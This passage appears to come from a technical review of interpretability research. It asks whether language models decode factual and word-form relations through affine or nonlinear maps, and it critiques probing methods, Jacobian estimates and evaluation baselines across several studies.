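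To measure how close a relation comes to this, they searched for matrices L and R that make Le₁ + Re₂ as short as possible on related pairs while keeping its length at least 1 on unrelated pairs. The error is the average squared length on the related pairs. They tested 40 relations with GloVe, an older set of word vectors, and two neural language models, RoBERTa and ModernBERT.

| Group of relations | Related pairs per relation | GloVe | RoBERTa | ModernBERT |
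|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflectional (plurals, tenses) | about 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Derivational (one word formed from another) | 101 to 202 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Encyclopaedic (country and language) | 104 to 284 | 0.470 | 0.469 | 0.455 |
| Lexical (antonyms, parts and wholes) | 209 to 1,988 | 0.920 | 0.814 | 0.836 |

Nedumpozhimana and colleagues conclude that word-form relations have a near-perfect linear encoding. However, the zeros follow from the small number of pairs. A GloVe vector has 300 coordinates, so two word vectors joined end to end have 600. With at most 202 related pairs, at least 398 independent directions are perpendicular to all of them. A matrix whose rows lie along those directions sends every related pair to zero, whatever the words mean.

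The matrices must also keep unrelated pairs away from zero. Suppose that the first words' vectors are linearly independent, and so are the second words' vectors. Let [x₁; y₁] and [x₂; y₂] be two related pairs. The unrelated pair [x₁; y₂] cannot be a linear combination of related pairs, because matching its first half would require using only [x₁; y₁], and matching its second half would require using only [x₂; y₂]. It therefore has a component perpendicular to all the related pairs. Multiplying the matrices by a large enough number brings its length after mapping above 1 and leaves the error at zero.

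The result would be the same for nouns matched with random plurals, as with the exact affine fit to eight subjects. RoBERTa and ModernBERT have longer vectors than GloVe, so they leave even more room for such a fit.

Encyclopaedic relations have few pairs too, yet their error is not zero, because words in them share answers. The United Kingdom goes with English, and India with both English and Hindi. The unrelated pair of the United Kingdom and Hindi is then an exact combination of related ones:

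[UK; Hindi] = [UK; English] − [India; English] + [India; Hindi].

If the matrices send the three pairs on the right to zero, they also send the pair on the left to zero. If they instead send it to a vector of length 1, the vectors for the three related pairs must have lengths that add up to at least 1, so their average squared length is at least 1/9. This holds for any word vectors, including random ones. On encyclopaedic relations, the three models' errors are within 0.016 of each other, as one would expect if the pattern of shared answers largely determined them. There is a further cause for lexical relations, which average 965 pairs, more than the 600 coordinates in GloVe.

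The test therefore measures both how far a relation is from one-to-one and how a model arranges its words. Shuffling the pairs, or scoring the matrices on pairs outside the fitting set, would help to separate the two, but Nedumpozhimana and colleagues report neither check. *Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models* gives better evidence that word-form relations are linear. It takes W from a model's derivatives instead of fitting it to word pairs, and for these relations Ws without an offset was almost as faithful as the full affine map.

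## A relation as a nonlinear function

Under the nonlinear-decoder model, no single affine map approximates the step from s to the answer across the relation's subjects. Researchers also use "nonlinear" for several other claims, and evidence for one is often not evidence for another.

### Four things called nonlinear

The network's own function F is nonlinear for every relation, including those where an affine map reproduces nearly all the answers. How well an affine map approximates F depends on how much F's slope changes from one subject of the relation to another.

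A multilayer probe is a small network that researchers train to read the answer from s. With one hidden layer it computes W₁ · ReLU(W₂s), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. This nonlinearity is part of the probe. If the probe works on new subjects, s contains information about the answer, but the language model's later layers may extract it differently or not use it.

Some maps are affine within each group of subjects but not across groups. Every ReLU network has this form, since a single matrix and offset describe it for all inputs that activate the same hidden units. A relation could likewise need one matrix for European countries and another for Asian ones. If each group contains only one subject, every relation is affine within groups, because some matrix and offset always fit a single subject.

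A network may also store an attribute in curved form, for example by placing the seven weekdays around a circle. No single direction in the plane of that circle puts the days in order from Monday to Sunday, yet a linear map can still name the day. If a day sits at the angle θ, its coordinates are (cos θ, sin θ). Give the day at angle θⱼ the score

cos θ cos θⱼ + sin θ sin θⱼ = cos(θ − θⱼ).

This is a linear function of the coordinates, and it is largest for the right day. Curved storage therefore doesn't imply nonlinear decoding.

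The two senses are easy to confuse. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports no known case of a pretrained large language model that represents a causal variable nonlinearly. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) cites strong evidence that neural networks encode some concepts nonlinearly. Both refer to the same work by Engels and colleagues on features that need several dimensions, but the first paper counts these features as linear and the second counts them as nonlinear. A less disputed example of nonlinear representation is the "onion" representations that small recurrent networks develop when trained to repeat sequences of symbols. In these, a vector's size carries information as well as its direction.

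### An answer that no affine map can read

Suppose a subject has two properties, x and y, each equal to 1 or −1, and the subject state is (x, y). The network computes the exclusive-or of the two properties, so it outputs A when they agree and B when they differ.

Let u and v be the unembedding vectors of A and B. Under an affine map, the score of A minus the score of B is (u − v)·(Ws + b), which has the form px + qy + c for some numbers p, q and c. This difference must be positive when the answer is A and negative when the answer is B.

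| Subject state | Answer | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | A | p + q + c > 0 |
| (−1, −1) | A | −p − q + c > 0 |
| (1, −1) | B | p − q + c < 0 |
| (−1, 1) | B | −p + q + c < 0 |

Adding the two conditions for A gives 2c > 0, and adding the two for B gives 2c < 0, so no W and b can satisfy all four. Other tokens in the vocabulary make no difference, because A must still score higher than B for two subjects and lower for the other two. An affine map can get at most three of the four subjects right. For example, with p = q = 1 and c = −1, it fails only at (−1, −1).

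Real activations have thousands of coordinates, and an affine map can fit four subjects exactly if their states also differ in coordinates other than x and y. But its accuracy on new subjects cannot exceed 75% if the four combinations of x and y are equally common and the other coordinates are unrelated to which combination a subject has. For any given values of those coordinates, their only effect is to change c, so the map still gets at most three of the four combinations right.

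Now add the product xy as a third coordinate. The states become (1, 1, 1), (−1, −1, 1), (1, −1, −1) and (−1, 1, −1), and the third coordinate alone gives the answer, so a linear map is enough. A probe with two hidden units can also solve the original problem, using

ReLU(x + y) + ReLU(−x − y) − 1,

which equals 1 for both A subjects and −1 for both B subjects. It is affine on each side of the line x + y = 0, with a different formula on each side.

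If a layer computes the product and adds it to the activation, a relation that was nonlinear one layer earlier becomes affine from that layer onwards. A claim that a relation is nonlinear is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the layer at which one reads s.

### The colour of an Othello disc

An exclusive-or of this kind misled researchers studying a network trained on the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board, and each move flips the opposing discs it traps in a line. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer on 20 million games of random legal moves. The network received only the sequence of squares played. Its top prediction for the next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time.

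Li and colleagues then trained probes to read from the activations whether each square was empty, black or white. Linear probes were wrong at least 20% of the time at every layer, compared with 27% to 29% on an untrained network. A probe with one hidden layer was wrong 1.7% of the time at the best layer, compared with at least 25% on the untrained network. They concluded that if the network represented the board, it did not do so in a simple linear form.

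Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, studied the same trained network but relabeled each disc by whether it belonged to the player about to move.

| Probe | Labels | Best accuracy across layers |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Black, white, empty | 75.0% |
| One hidden layer | Black, white, empty | 98.7% |
| Linear | Mine, yours, empty | 99.6% |

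The players alternate, so "mine" means black on odd moves and white on even ones. Let x be 1 when black is to move and −1 otherwise, and let y be 1 when the disc belongs to the player to move and −1 otherwise. The disc is black exactly when xy = 1, as in the proof above. The linear probes' accuracy on colours also fits this account. About 53% of the squares were empty, so a probe that recognised every empty square and guessed the colour of each disc would be right about 76% of the time.

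The later layers use the linear directions. When Nanda and colleagues added the "mine" or "yours" direction for one square to the activations, the network predicted moves that were legal on the altered board, with an average of 0.10 errors per position, compared with 2.72 without the edit. Li and colleagues' more complicated method, which adjusted the activations by gradient descent through the nonlinear probe, averaged 0.12 errors.

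Later work supports both the board representation and its linear form. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) found that a linear probe for "mine" and "yours" succeeds even on a one-layer network. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) tested seven language models and reported up to 99% accuracy in matching their representations to board positions without labelled examples.

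The 2022 measurement was correct, since no linear probe reads the colours well, but it was wrong to generalise from one set of labels to the whole representation. Nanda and colleagues compare this to a neuron that holds the square of the distance between two objects. Its representation is nonlinear for someone looking for distance, but linear for someone looking for squared distance, the quantity used in Newton's law of gravitation.

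Researchers have less freedom to choose the target for a relation than for an Othello board, because the language model has to output the answer token, whereas the Othello network never outputs a colour. But the same structure can still arise, since the answer may depend on the product of two properties that the subject state s represents linearly. An affine map from s to the answer would then fail.

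### From a failed affine map to a nonlinear decoder

The best-known argument that a language model decodes some relations nonlinearly concerns company CEOs. Hernandez and colleagues tried five ways of building an affine map in GPT-J, including their Jacobian estimate, a regression and a constant offset. None exceeded 6% faithfulness, although GPT-J correctly named the CEOs of 69 companies. They inferred that the network uses a more complicated, nonlinear method for these facts. Most relations with this pattern had names of people or companies as answers, and Hernandez and colleagues suggested that these sets of names may be too large for the network to encode linearly at a single layer.

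Besides these results, the inference requires that no other affine map would have worked, that s already contained the answer, and that the network took the answer from s and not from another position.

The experiments don't rule out an affine map. The regression was fitted to only eight companies, and the offset and the identity are narrow special cases of the affine map. The Jacobian estimate also failed in the family models of Kim and colleagues, on relations that a matrix fitted to many labelled pairs could decode. Using all the available data wouldn't settle the question, because the dataset contains only 298 companies. Some affine map would fit every one of them, and if it failed on new companies, the reason might only be that there were too few examples.

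CEOs are also hard to predict for reasons unrelated to the shape of F. Rohweder and colleagues point out that the relations for company CEO, father and mother each have hundreds of possible answers and about one subject per answer. A map for CEOs must therefore rank the right name above every other name in the vocabulary. The score depends on the first token, which for a person is usually a first name or a piece of one. Different subjects can also share a name, and Rohweder and colleagues found that OLMo-3-7B confused obscure actors with better-known people who had the same surname.

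A wrong choice of layer is a less likely explanation, because Hernandez and colleagues found the same failure at every layer they tried. But their method can't properly test the last layers, where the Jacobian shrinks to zero even if s still contains the answer. Trained probes can test those layers. When Ravfogel and colleagues trained affine probes on facts about companies, the last layer worked best in three of the five models. Such a probe shows that the layer contains the information, but the network can't be decoding it from there.

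Information about the company may also reach the last token from other positions, which Hernandez and colleagues call leakage. If the network relies on these positions, o is not a function of s alone, so no decoder of s, linear or nonlinear, can fully reproduce it.

The remaining possibility is that s does not yet contain the answer. Attention might carry only the company's identity to the last token, where an MLP looks up the CEO. F would then be strongly nonlinear, so the conclusion would be true in one sense, but the network would not be decoding the CEO from s.

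To separate these explanations, one can train an affine probe and a multilayer probe on the same subjects, then test both on new subjects.

| Affine probe | Multilayer probe | Most likely reading |
|---|---|---|
| Works | Works | An affine map exists, and the Jacobian estimate missed it |
| Fails | Works | The answer depends on s in a way that is hard to read affinely |
| Fails | Fails | The answer is not in s at this layer, or there are too few subjects |

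Hernandez and colleagues did not train a nonlinear decoder, so the CEO result could belong in any row. *Refit the Probe* (2026) compared linear and nonlinear probes on small networks trained on formal tasks. In one analysis of a transformer, the linear probe scored 0.961 and a one-hidden-layer probe scored 0.969. In models trained with a different kind of supervision, the linear probe scored only 0.560 and the nonlinear probe 0.525, so the poor scores there did not come from restricting the probe to linear functions.

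### What a flexible decoder can learn by itself

The middle row of that table is the best evidence for a nonlinear relation, but a flexible probe may succeed because it has learned the task itself. If no two inputs share an activation, a large enough probe with enough data can learn any labelling of the inputs.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed checking a probe with a control task. For a real task such as labelling each word as a noun, verb and so on, the control task assigns every distinct word one of the same 45 labels at random, so "run" might be labelled a preposition in every sentence. A probe can learn the control task only by memorising words. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task, and measured it for probes on ELMo, an early language model that gives each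 word a vector that depends on its context.

| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large nonlinear probe gained only a tenth of a percentage point on the real task but became much better at memorising. Dropout, a common way to constrain a probe by switching off random units during training, did not help. A linear probe also memorised, learning 71.2% of the random labels.

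The control task also has a weakness, which is that selectivity measures the probe and the representation together. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that success on random labels is due entirely to the probe. If it were, the probe should learn them equally well from any representation. But Hewitt and Liang's linear probe had a selectivity of 26.0 on ELMo's first layer and 31.4 on its second, a difference they attribute to word identity being easier to read from the first.

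For relations, testing on unseen subjects prevents simple memorisation, because no probe can predict a randomly assigned CEO for a company outside its training set. Memorising worked in Hewitt and Liang's tests because most words appeared in both training and test sentences. But even on unseen subjects, a flexible probe can combine clues. It might infer a footballer's nationality from the spelling of a surname and the league of a club, even if the network uses neither. Control tasks do not detect this, but researchers can test for it by editing the network's activations to change what the probe reads and checking whether the network's answer also changes, as in the Othello experiments.

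The problem remains under interventions if the map between activations and concepts is unrestricted. Causal abstraction tests whether a network carries out a proposed algorithm. Researchers choose a map from activations to the algorithm's variables, replace one variable with its value from another input, and check whether the network's output changes as the algorithm predicts. The share of outputs that match the prediction is the interchange intervention accuracy.

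Sutter and colleagues proved that if the map can be any invertible function, every algorithm for a task passes this test on every network that solves the task. The proof needs four more conditions:

- The set of possible inputs is countable, as it is for text.
- Different inputs always produce different activations at each layer.
- At each layer, some activation leads to every possible output.
- The order of the algorithm's steps fits the order of the network's layers.

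Each input produces a different activation, so an unrestricted map can recover the input from the activation, compute any variable the algorithm needs and place it in any chosen coordinates. The proof therefore guarantees a match between the network and the algorithm without showing anything about how the network works.

Sutter and colleagues found the same effect in experiments. In one task, a sentence introduces two people, one gives something to the other, and the model must name the recipient. With an eight-layer nonlinear map, they matched an algorithm for this task almost perfectly to language models with random weights. In a 410-million-parameter model, the match was near-perfect throughout training, although the model began to learn the task only around step 3,000. The accuracy of linear maps rose roughly in line with the model's own ability. However, the nonlinear map failed when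 the test sentences used names that were not in the training sentences.

If no two subjects have the same state, there is always a nonlinear decoder that maps each state to its right answer. The hypothesis is therefore testable only if we limit the decoder, test it on new subjects, or preferably do both. Restricting the decoder to affine maps helps, but is not enough by itself when there are fewer subjects than coordinates. Sutter and colleagues offer no general rule for choosing a map. They advise a linear one where there is reason to expect linear encoding, and otherwise an explicit trade-off between accuracy and complexity.

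### A nonlinear selector with linear contents

A network can need a nonlinear step to answer questions about many relations and still be exactly affine for each one. Ravfogel and colleagues built such a network by hand. Each subject's vector is a stack of blocks, one for each relation, and each block contains a code of 1s and −1s for the subject's answer. The relation's vector contains only its number, j. Attention adds the two together, and an MLP computes, for each block v with number k,

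ReLU(v − 2|j − k|) − ReLU(−v − 2|j − k|),

and sums the results. When k = j, this returns v itself. Otherwise it subtracts at least 2 from numbers no larger than 1, so both terms are zero.

Suppose relation 1 is "capital" and relation 2 is "currency", and France has the blocks (1, −1) for Paris and (−1, −1) for the euro. When j = 1, the MLP returns (1, −1) from the capital block and zeros from the currency block, so the output is the code for Paris. When j = 2, it returns (−1, −1), the code for the euro.

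For a fixed relation, this decoder is equivalent to multiplying the subject's vector by a matrix that keeps one block and discards the others. The nonlinearity is needed only to switch between relations. Without it, the object's vector o would equal Ws + Vr + b, where s and r are the vectors of the subject and the relation. This is the translation model with one matrix shared by all relations, and it forces the difference between the vectors for Paris and Tokyo to equal the difference between those for the euro and the yen. Selecting a block requires the subject and relation to interact, as the two inputs do in exclusive-or. In real models the relation is part of the prompt, so fixing that part also fixes the setting of the switch.

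The construction stores all the facts about N subjects and R relations in vectors of 6R log₂ N + 1 coordinates. Training produces a similar solution. In the one-layer transformers that Ravfogel and colleagues trained, a separate matrix for each relation can extract the answers from the subjects' vectors. These transformers learned every random fact about 4,096 subjects and up to 16 relations when the vectors had at least 128 coordinates.

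They also tested whether the MLP stores facts or only selects them. They replaced every fact with a new random one and used the fitted matrices to compute subject vectors that would encode the new answers. Without retraining, the MLP gave many of the new answers correctly. Its mistakes were also consistent with selecting facts rather than storing them. In networks too small to hold everything, with 48 coordinates for 16 relations, 84% of errors were the right subject's answer to a different relation, compared with 0.37% expected by chance.

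A control experiment bears on the CEO argument. Ravfogel and colleagues trained the same kind of network but kept the subjects' vectors fixed at random values, so the networks had to store the facts in their other weights. With enough coordinates, these networks also answered every question correctly. The matrices did no better than chance at predicting the answers from the subjects' vectors, because random vectors contain no information about the answers. An affine map from s therefore fails despite the network's perfect answers, and a nonlinear probe would also fail on new subjects, since the facts are in the later computation.

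Pretrained models may use both kinds of storage. On facts from T-REx, a dataset that links Wikipedia text to a human-curated database, affine probes ranked the first token of the correct answer highest for 53% to 55% of unseen subjects in three models, compared with 14% to 18% for always guessing the most common answer. Accuracy was about 85% for spoken languages and 30% to 40% for places of birth. These scores required more examples than the eight used for each Jacobian estimate, and the probes were trained to predict the answer's unembedding vector instead of the object state.

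Ravfogel and colleagues therefore show that more data can uncover affine structure, but they did not test the relations that led to the claim of nonlinear decoding. Their company probes cover founders, headquarters and four other attributes, but not CEOs. Their people probes omit fathers and mothers, although the data-collection prompt included both.

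## How the three models compare on the same relations

In 2023, Hernandez and colleagues ran the first experiment comparing some of these maps, using GPT-J, GPT-2-XL and LLaMA-13B. Later studies used different networks, relations or ways of fitting the map. No single study has tested an offset, an affine map and a nonlinear decoder on the same facts, so comparing all three requires combining results from separate studies.

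### Five maps on 47 relations

The 47 relations contain 11,089 examples, and Hernandez and colleagues kept only the 5,474 that GPT-J answered correctly. For each relation, they drew eight subjects at random, estimated every map from those eight and tested it on the others. They did this 24 times with new draws and averaged the results.

They compared the Jacobian map βWs + b with four alternatives:

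- the same kind of map, starting from the subject's raw token vector instead of a middle layer
- a linear regression from s to o, fitted to the eight subjects
- the offset s + b
- the identity, which applies the unembedding directly to s

The Jacobian map was the most faithful of the five in all four categories of relation: factual, commonsense, linguistic and bias. In 48% of the relations, it matched GPT-J on more than 60% of the subjects. The offset and the identity scored poorly, which suggests that both W and b are needed. The map also scored poorly when applied to raw token vectors, which shows that it relies on what the early layers add to the representation of the subject's name.

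Relations that were easy for one network tended to be easy for the other two. The rank correlation between scores was 0.85 for GPT-J and GPT-2-XL, 0.71 for GPT-J and LLaMA-13B, and 0.58 for GPT-2-XL and LLaMA-13B.

The comparison favoured the Jacobian map, though. It had a scale factor β to tune, and Hernandez and colleagues chose its layer for each relation by how well the map could edit the network. The offset had nothing to tune, and the regression had too few examples to learn much. The experiment is evidence against the plain offset, but not against the fairer translation As + b.

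The 48% figure also depends on which relations are in the set. Of the 46 relations with a reported GPT-J score, 22 score above 0.60. These include 12 of the 14 relations with ten or fewer different answers, such as a person's sport or a fruit's colour, but only 10 of the other 32. Hernandez and colleagues showed that the affine map beats random guessing, but when a relation has only a few answers, always naming the most common one is a stronger strategy than guessing at random. Guessing cannot explain the best scores on relations with many answers, such as 0.98 on comparatives (57 possible answers) and 0.95 on past tenses (76).

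### The same relations in a newer model

Rohweder and colleagues repeated the Jacobian estimate on OLMo-3-7B, using the 28 relations whose subjects are named entities. The table compares some of the resulting faithfulness scores with those for GPT-J.

| Relation | Different answers | GPT-J | OLMo-3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country's largest city | 24 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Country's capital | 24 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
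| Athlete's sport | 5 | 0.76 | 0.95 |
| Landmark's continent | 5 | 0.56 | 0.92 |
| Landmark's country | 91 | 0.36 | 0.80 |
| Company that makes a product | 30 | 0.31 | 0.68 |
| Company's headquarters | 163 | 0.21 | 0.54 |
| Gender suggested by a name | 2 | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| Country's currency | 23 | 0.58 | 0.40 |
| Person's mother | 962 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| Person's father | 968 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Company's CEO | 287 | 0.06 | 0.05 |

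In both networks, the map works well for capitals and fails for parents and CEOs. On the relations in between, OLMo often scores much higher, by 0.44 for the country of a landmark. Some of that gap may reflect a real difference between the networks, but the procedures also differ. Rohweder and colleagues tried six layers and six values of β for each relation, then kept the combination with the highest faithfulness on the subjects they reported. They also scored every subject, including the eight whose Jacobians they averaged and the eight they used as worked examples in the prompt. For capitals, 87.5% means 21 of 24 countries, and 16 of those 24 had been used in the Jacobian average or the prompt.

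Choosing the best of 36 settings inflates scores most for relations with few subjects. If every setting had a true faithfulness of 0.75 and their errors were independent, the best setting would score about 0.92 on average with 24 subjects. With 942 fathers and a true faithfulness of 0.07, the best score would average only about 0.09. The real inflation is smaller because neighbouring settings make many of the same errors. The low scores for parents are therefore more trustworthy than the high scores for countries.

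### The matrix alone and the offset alone

In *Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models*, Xia and Kalita tested the parts of the Jacobian map separately. They used the Bigger Analogy Test Set, which has 40 relations with 50 word pairs each. As before, they estimated each map from eight pairs and tested it on other pairs that GPT-J got right.

The first piece of the affine map is the product Ws, without b. The scale factor β can also be omitted, because scaling a vector does not change which token scores highest. On 14 word-form relations, such as plurals, Ws reached 90% faithfulness and the full affine map reached 95%. On the other relations, Ws reached 40% and the affine map 61%.

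For the offset, Xia and Kalita tried both the mean of o − s and the vector b from the Jacobian map. Neither could reproduce word forms, but both did well on the relations of meaning and general knowledge where dropping b from the affine map hurt performance most. So the map's matrix and offset matter for different relations.

The clearest example comes from Llama-7b, in languages other than English. For the colours of things, Ws scored 19%, the offset s + b scored 45% and the affine map scored 70%. For plurals in German, French, Hungarian and Portuguese, Ws scored 56% and the affine map 68%. Xia and Kalita conclude that the colour relation is mainly additive. But the offset could get much of its 45% without linking any object to its colour, by pushing every output towards colour words so that a common colour is often the answer. Xia and Kalita don't report a score for always answering with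 the most common colour, so it is unknown how much of the 45% comes from this effect.

The high scores on word forms need a similar check, because a word and its derived form usually begin with the same letters. For nouns ending in "-ness", the top token from Ws was only the stem in 35 of 48 cases and the full word in 7. If the tokenizer splits the longer word, the network's own first token is also a stem, and a map that copies the start of the subject counts as faithful. Plurals do not have this problem, because the top token was the correct plural in all 42 cases, including irregular forms such as "children" and "women".

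### A probe trained on the model's own answers

In *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models*, Valer, Gresele and colleagues trained an affine map instead of deriving it from Jacobians. Their subjects are whole sentences, and their four relations are questions about a sentence: which of 20 languages it is in, its tense, whether it states a fact or an opinion, and whether it is true. Each dataset has between 8,090 and 10,000 sentences. They used 80% for training and the rest for testing, and ran the experiments on Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B.

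The method has three steps. First, they give the network the sentence together with the question and a list of allowed answers, and record the probability p(y) of each allowed answer y. Second, they give the network the sentence alone and take the activation f at its last token. Third, they train a probe with a weight vector w and a number b for each answer, which predicts

q(y) = exp(w_y · f + b_y) / (sum of the same expression over all allowed answers).

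Training makes the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two distributions as small as possible:

KL = sum over y of p(y) log [p(y) / q(y)].

This is zero when the probe gives exactly the network's probabilities. The probe is a reduced version of the affine model, in which w_y replaces Wᵀu for an answer with unembedding vector u. It learns w_y only for the few answers it needs.

The table shows how well each method matched Gemma's most likely answer, using states from a middle layer, as measured by the F1 score. F1 combines precision and recall and equals 1 for a perfect match. For the shuffled baseline, Valer and colleagues trained the same probe after randomly reassigning the activations to different sentences.

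| Question | Shuffled baseline | Jacobian map | Trained probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 0.13 | 0.48 | 0.62 |
| Tense | 0.30 | 0.48 | 0.95 |
| Fact or opinion | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| Truth | 0.47 | 0.92 | 0.90 |

The relations were easier to decode from Llama, where the trained probe scored 0.98 on language, 0.95 on tense, 0.88 on fact or opinion and 0.94 on truth. The Jacobian map again came close to the probe only on truth.

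For tense, an affine map from the sentence's state to the answer exists, but the Jacobian estimate misses it. The same could be true for CEOs, so the failure of the Jacobian map there is weaker evidence for a nonlinear decoder. However, tense has only three possible answers, while CEOs have hundreds, so the two cases may differ.

The test may have been harder for the Jacobian map than for the probe. Valer and colleagues estimated the map from five examples and used a different prompt for it, which changes the network's behaviour. They also tried no β above 5. In Llama, the best β was 5 for the three questions on which the map did badly, and 2.5 for truth. The best value for those three questions may therefore be above 5, as Xia and Kalita's value of 7 was. The limited range cannot explain Gemma's result on tense, where the best β was 2.5.

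### Regression with enough subjects

In *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked four instruction-tuned models about invented people, companies and stars. The models made up answers more often when the relation was more linear. The correlation across 15 relations was between 0.58 and 0.84, depending on the model.

To measure linearity, they fitted W and b by ridge regression, which penalises large entries in W. They used three quarters of each relation's subjects for fitting and the rest for testing. They read s halfway through each network, without tuning for individual relations. They kept only relations with at least 41 pairs, so their 28 relations differ from the 28 in the OLMo study. This rule excludes capitals, which have 24 pairs, and adds several word relations.

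| Network | Affine map | Most common answer |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 0.53 | 0.20 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.56 | 0.20 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.54 | 0.20 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.55 | 0.20 |

These are average faithfulness scores on new subjects. The last column gives the score for always producing the answer the network gave most often for the subjects used for fitting. The affine map scores about 0.35 higher than this baseline, which is good evidence that it uses information specific to each subject.

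Regression did worse than the Jacobian map when Hernandez and colleagues fitted it to eight subjects, but here it works well enough to be a serious alternative. It needed the penalty because every relation had fewer fitting subjects than coordinates. In all four networks, penalised regression predicted the object states of new subjects better than unpenalised regression did.

Lu and colleagues also fitted an offset to the same subjects and scored it by how much closer it brings s to o in angle. This score still predicted which relations produce made-up answers. It does not show that offsets recover individual facts, because an offset that moves every output towards the right kind of word would also reduce the angle.

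### Why the scores do not line up

The faithfulness of 0.59 in GPT-J and the F1 score of 0.62 in Gemma measure different things. The studies differ in what counts as a match, the number of candidate answers, and how the researchers chose the settings.

| Study | A match means agreement with | Competing answers | Choice of layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and colleagues | the network's top token, on facts it gets right | whole vocabulary | best for editing, per relation |
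| Xia and Kalita | the network's top token, on facts it gets right | whole vocabulary | best of layers 3 to 9 in GPT-J |
| Rohweder and colleagues | the network's top token, right or wrong | whole vocabulary | best on the scored subjects |
| Valer and colleagues (probe) | the network's answer, right or wrong | 2 to 20 allowed answers | middle layer |
| Lu and colleagues | the network's top token, on facts it gets right | whole vocabulary | halfway, fixed in advance |

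A probe can agree with the network much more closely than with the truth. When classifying statements as fact or opinion, Llama scored 0.63 against the true labels, just below the 0.64 for always choosing the more common label. The probe's F1 score was 0.88 against Llama's answers but 0.63 against the true labels, because it had learned to reproduce Llama's mistakes. A study that keeps only the network's correct answers cannot show this difference, and it also selects the facts that the network recalls best.

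A map can match a model's top token without matching its other probabilities. Valer and colleagues also trained a linear classifier on Llama's top answers alone. On tense, its F1 score was 0.94, almost the same as the probe's 0.95. But its KL divergence from Llama's distribution was 0.76, worse than the shuffled baseline's 0.57 and far above the probe's 0.02. Either map could be used to predict the next word, but only the probe reproduces Llama's confidence.

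Most of these scores cover only the first token of the answer. In the data of Hernandez and colleagues, 287 different CEOs have only 208 different first tokens under GPT-J's tokenizer, and 968 fathers have only 400. Predicting the first token is therefore easier than naming the person, so the near-zero scores on these relations are worse than they look. First-token scoring can also make scores misleadingly high. Rohweder and colleagues first measured a perfect 1.000 for the years in which presidents were born or elected, because OLMo's tokenizer writes the space before a number as a separate token, and the map and the network both predicted that space. After the researchers moved the space into the prompt, the scores fell to 0.74 and 0.79.

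The number of competing answers matters as much. A score of 0.50 would be no better than guessing on the truth question, which has two allowed answers, but strong on the CEO relation, which has many possible answers, so each score needs a baseline for its own relation.

### The missing nonlinear decoder

All the maps so far are affine. In these studies, the nonlinear decoder is only an inference from the affine maps' failures. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to fit both a multilayer probe and an affine one on the subject–object facts that Hernandez and colleagues collected, or on similar facts.

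The bilinear score that Kim and colleagues tested on invented families does not fill the gap, because it is still linear in the subject's state.

*When VLMs Destroy What They Know* (2026) tested whether CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, keeps track of spatial relations in a caption. The study compared a linear probe with a nonlinear probe that has two hidden layers. In early layers the nonlinear probe recovered more than the linear one, reaching up to 0.214 on the study's measure. But the nonlinear probe reached 0.218 when given only a list of the caption's words, with no input from CLIP, and a linear probe reached 0.359 on the same list. By layer 10 the nonlinear probe's advantage had gone. The study concludes that the later layers had lost the relation, since a nonlinear code would have given the nonlinear probe an advantage.

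A study of factual relations would need a similar check on the input words alone, because a multilayer probe that beats an affine one on CEOs might be computing the answer from the company's name. If its lead is just as large on raw token vectors, the lead is not evidence of how the network stores the fact at the middle layer.

### A design that would separate the models

A test of the three models on the same relations would fit four decoders to the same states: the offset s + b; a fairer version of the offset, As + b, with one matrix A for all relations; the affine map Ws + b, with a separate matrix W for each relation; and a multilayer network from s to o. The improvement from the first to the second measures how much the plain offset loses because subject and object states have different coordinates. The improvement from the second to the third measures how much a separate matrix for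 each relation helps. Only an improvement from the third to the fourth would support a nonlinear decoder.

Researchers need to split the subjects into three groups, one for fitting, one for choosing β, the layer and the size of the network, and one for the final score. This prevents the inflation in the OLMo scores, but it requires more data than the present collections contain. With 24 countries, the measured score of a map whose true faithfulness is 0.88 has a standard error of about 0.07, so such a map is hard to tell apart from one at 0.75. Even the largest relation has far fewer subjects than GPT-J's activations have coordinates. Researchers could collect thousands of subjects per relation, or first reduce s to a few hundred directions chosen without looking at the answers.

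Some test objects should also be new. For instruments, this means removing every tuba player from the fitting data and then testing on tuba players. A probe with one weight vector per known answer cannot output "tuba", but a map that predicts o can, because the unembedding covers every token. If the map succeeds, it has captured a rule that extends beyond the answers in the fitting data. Failure is harder to interpret, because the fitting data may not include the directions in which tuba players differ from trumpeters. Capitals need no separate holdout, because every new country already brings a new answer.

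The comparison should also include each relation's score from always giving the most common answer among the subjects used for fitting. Lu and colleagues reported this baseline, which averages 0.20 over 28 relations. It would be much higher for a relation with two possible answers than for company CEOs, where answers rarely repeat.

All four decoders should read s at the same layer and predict o at the same layer. Otherwise, a difference in scores between an offset and a matrix could be due to the choice of layers. Since the best layer may differ between decoders, the fairest report would give all four scores at every layer.

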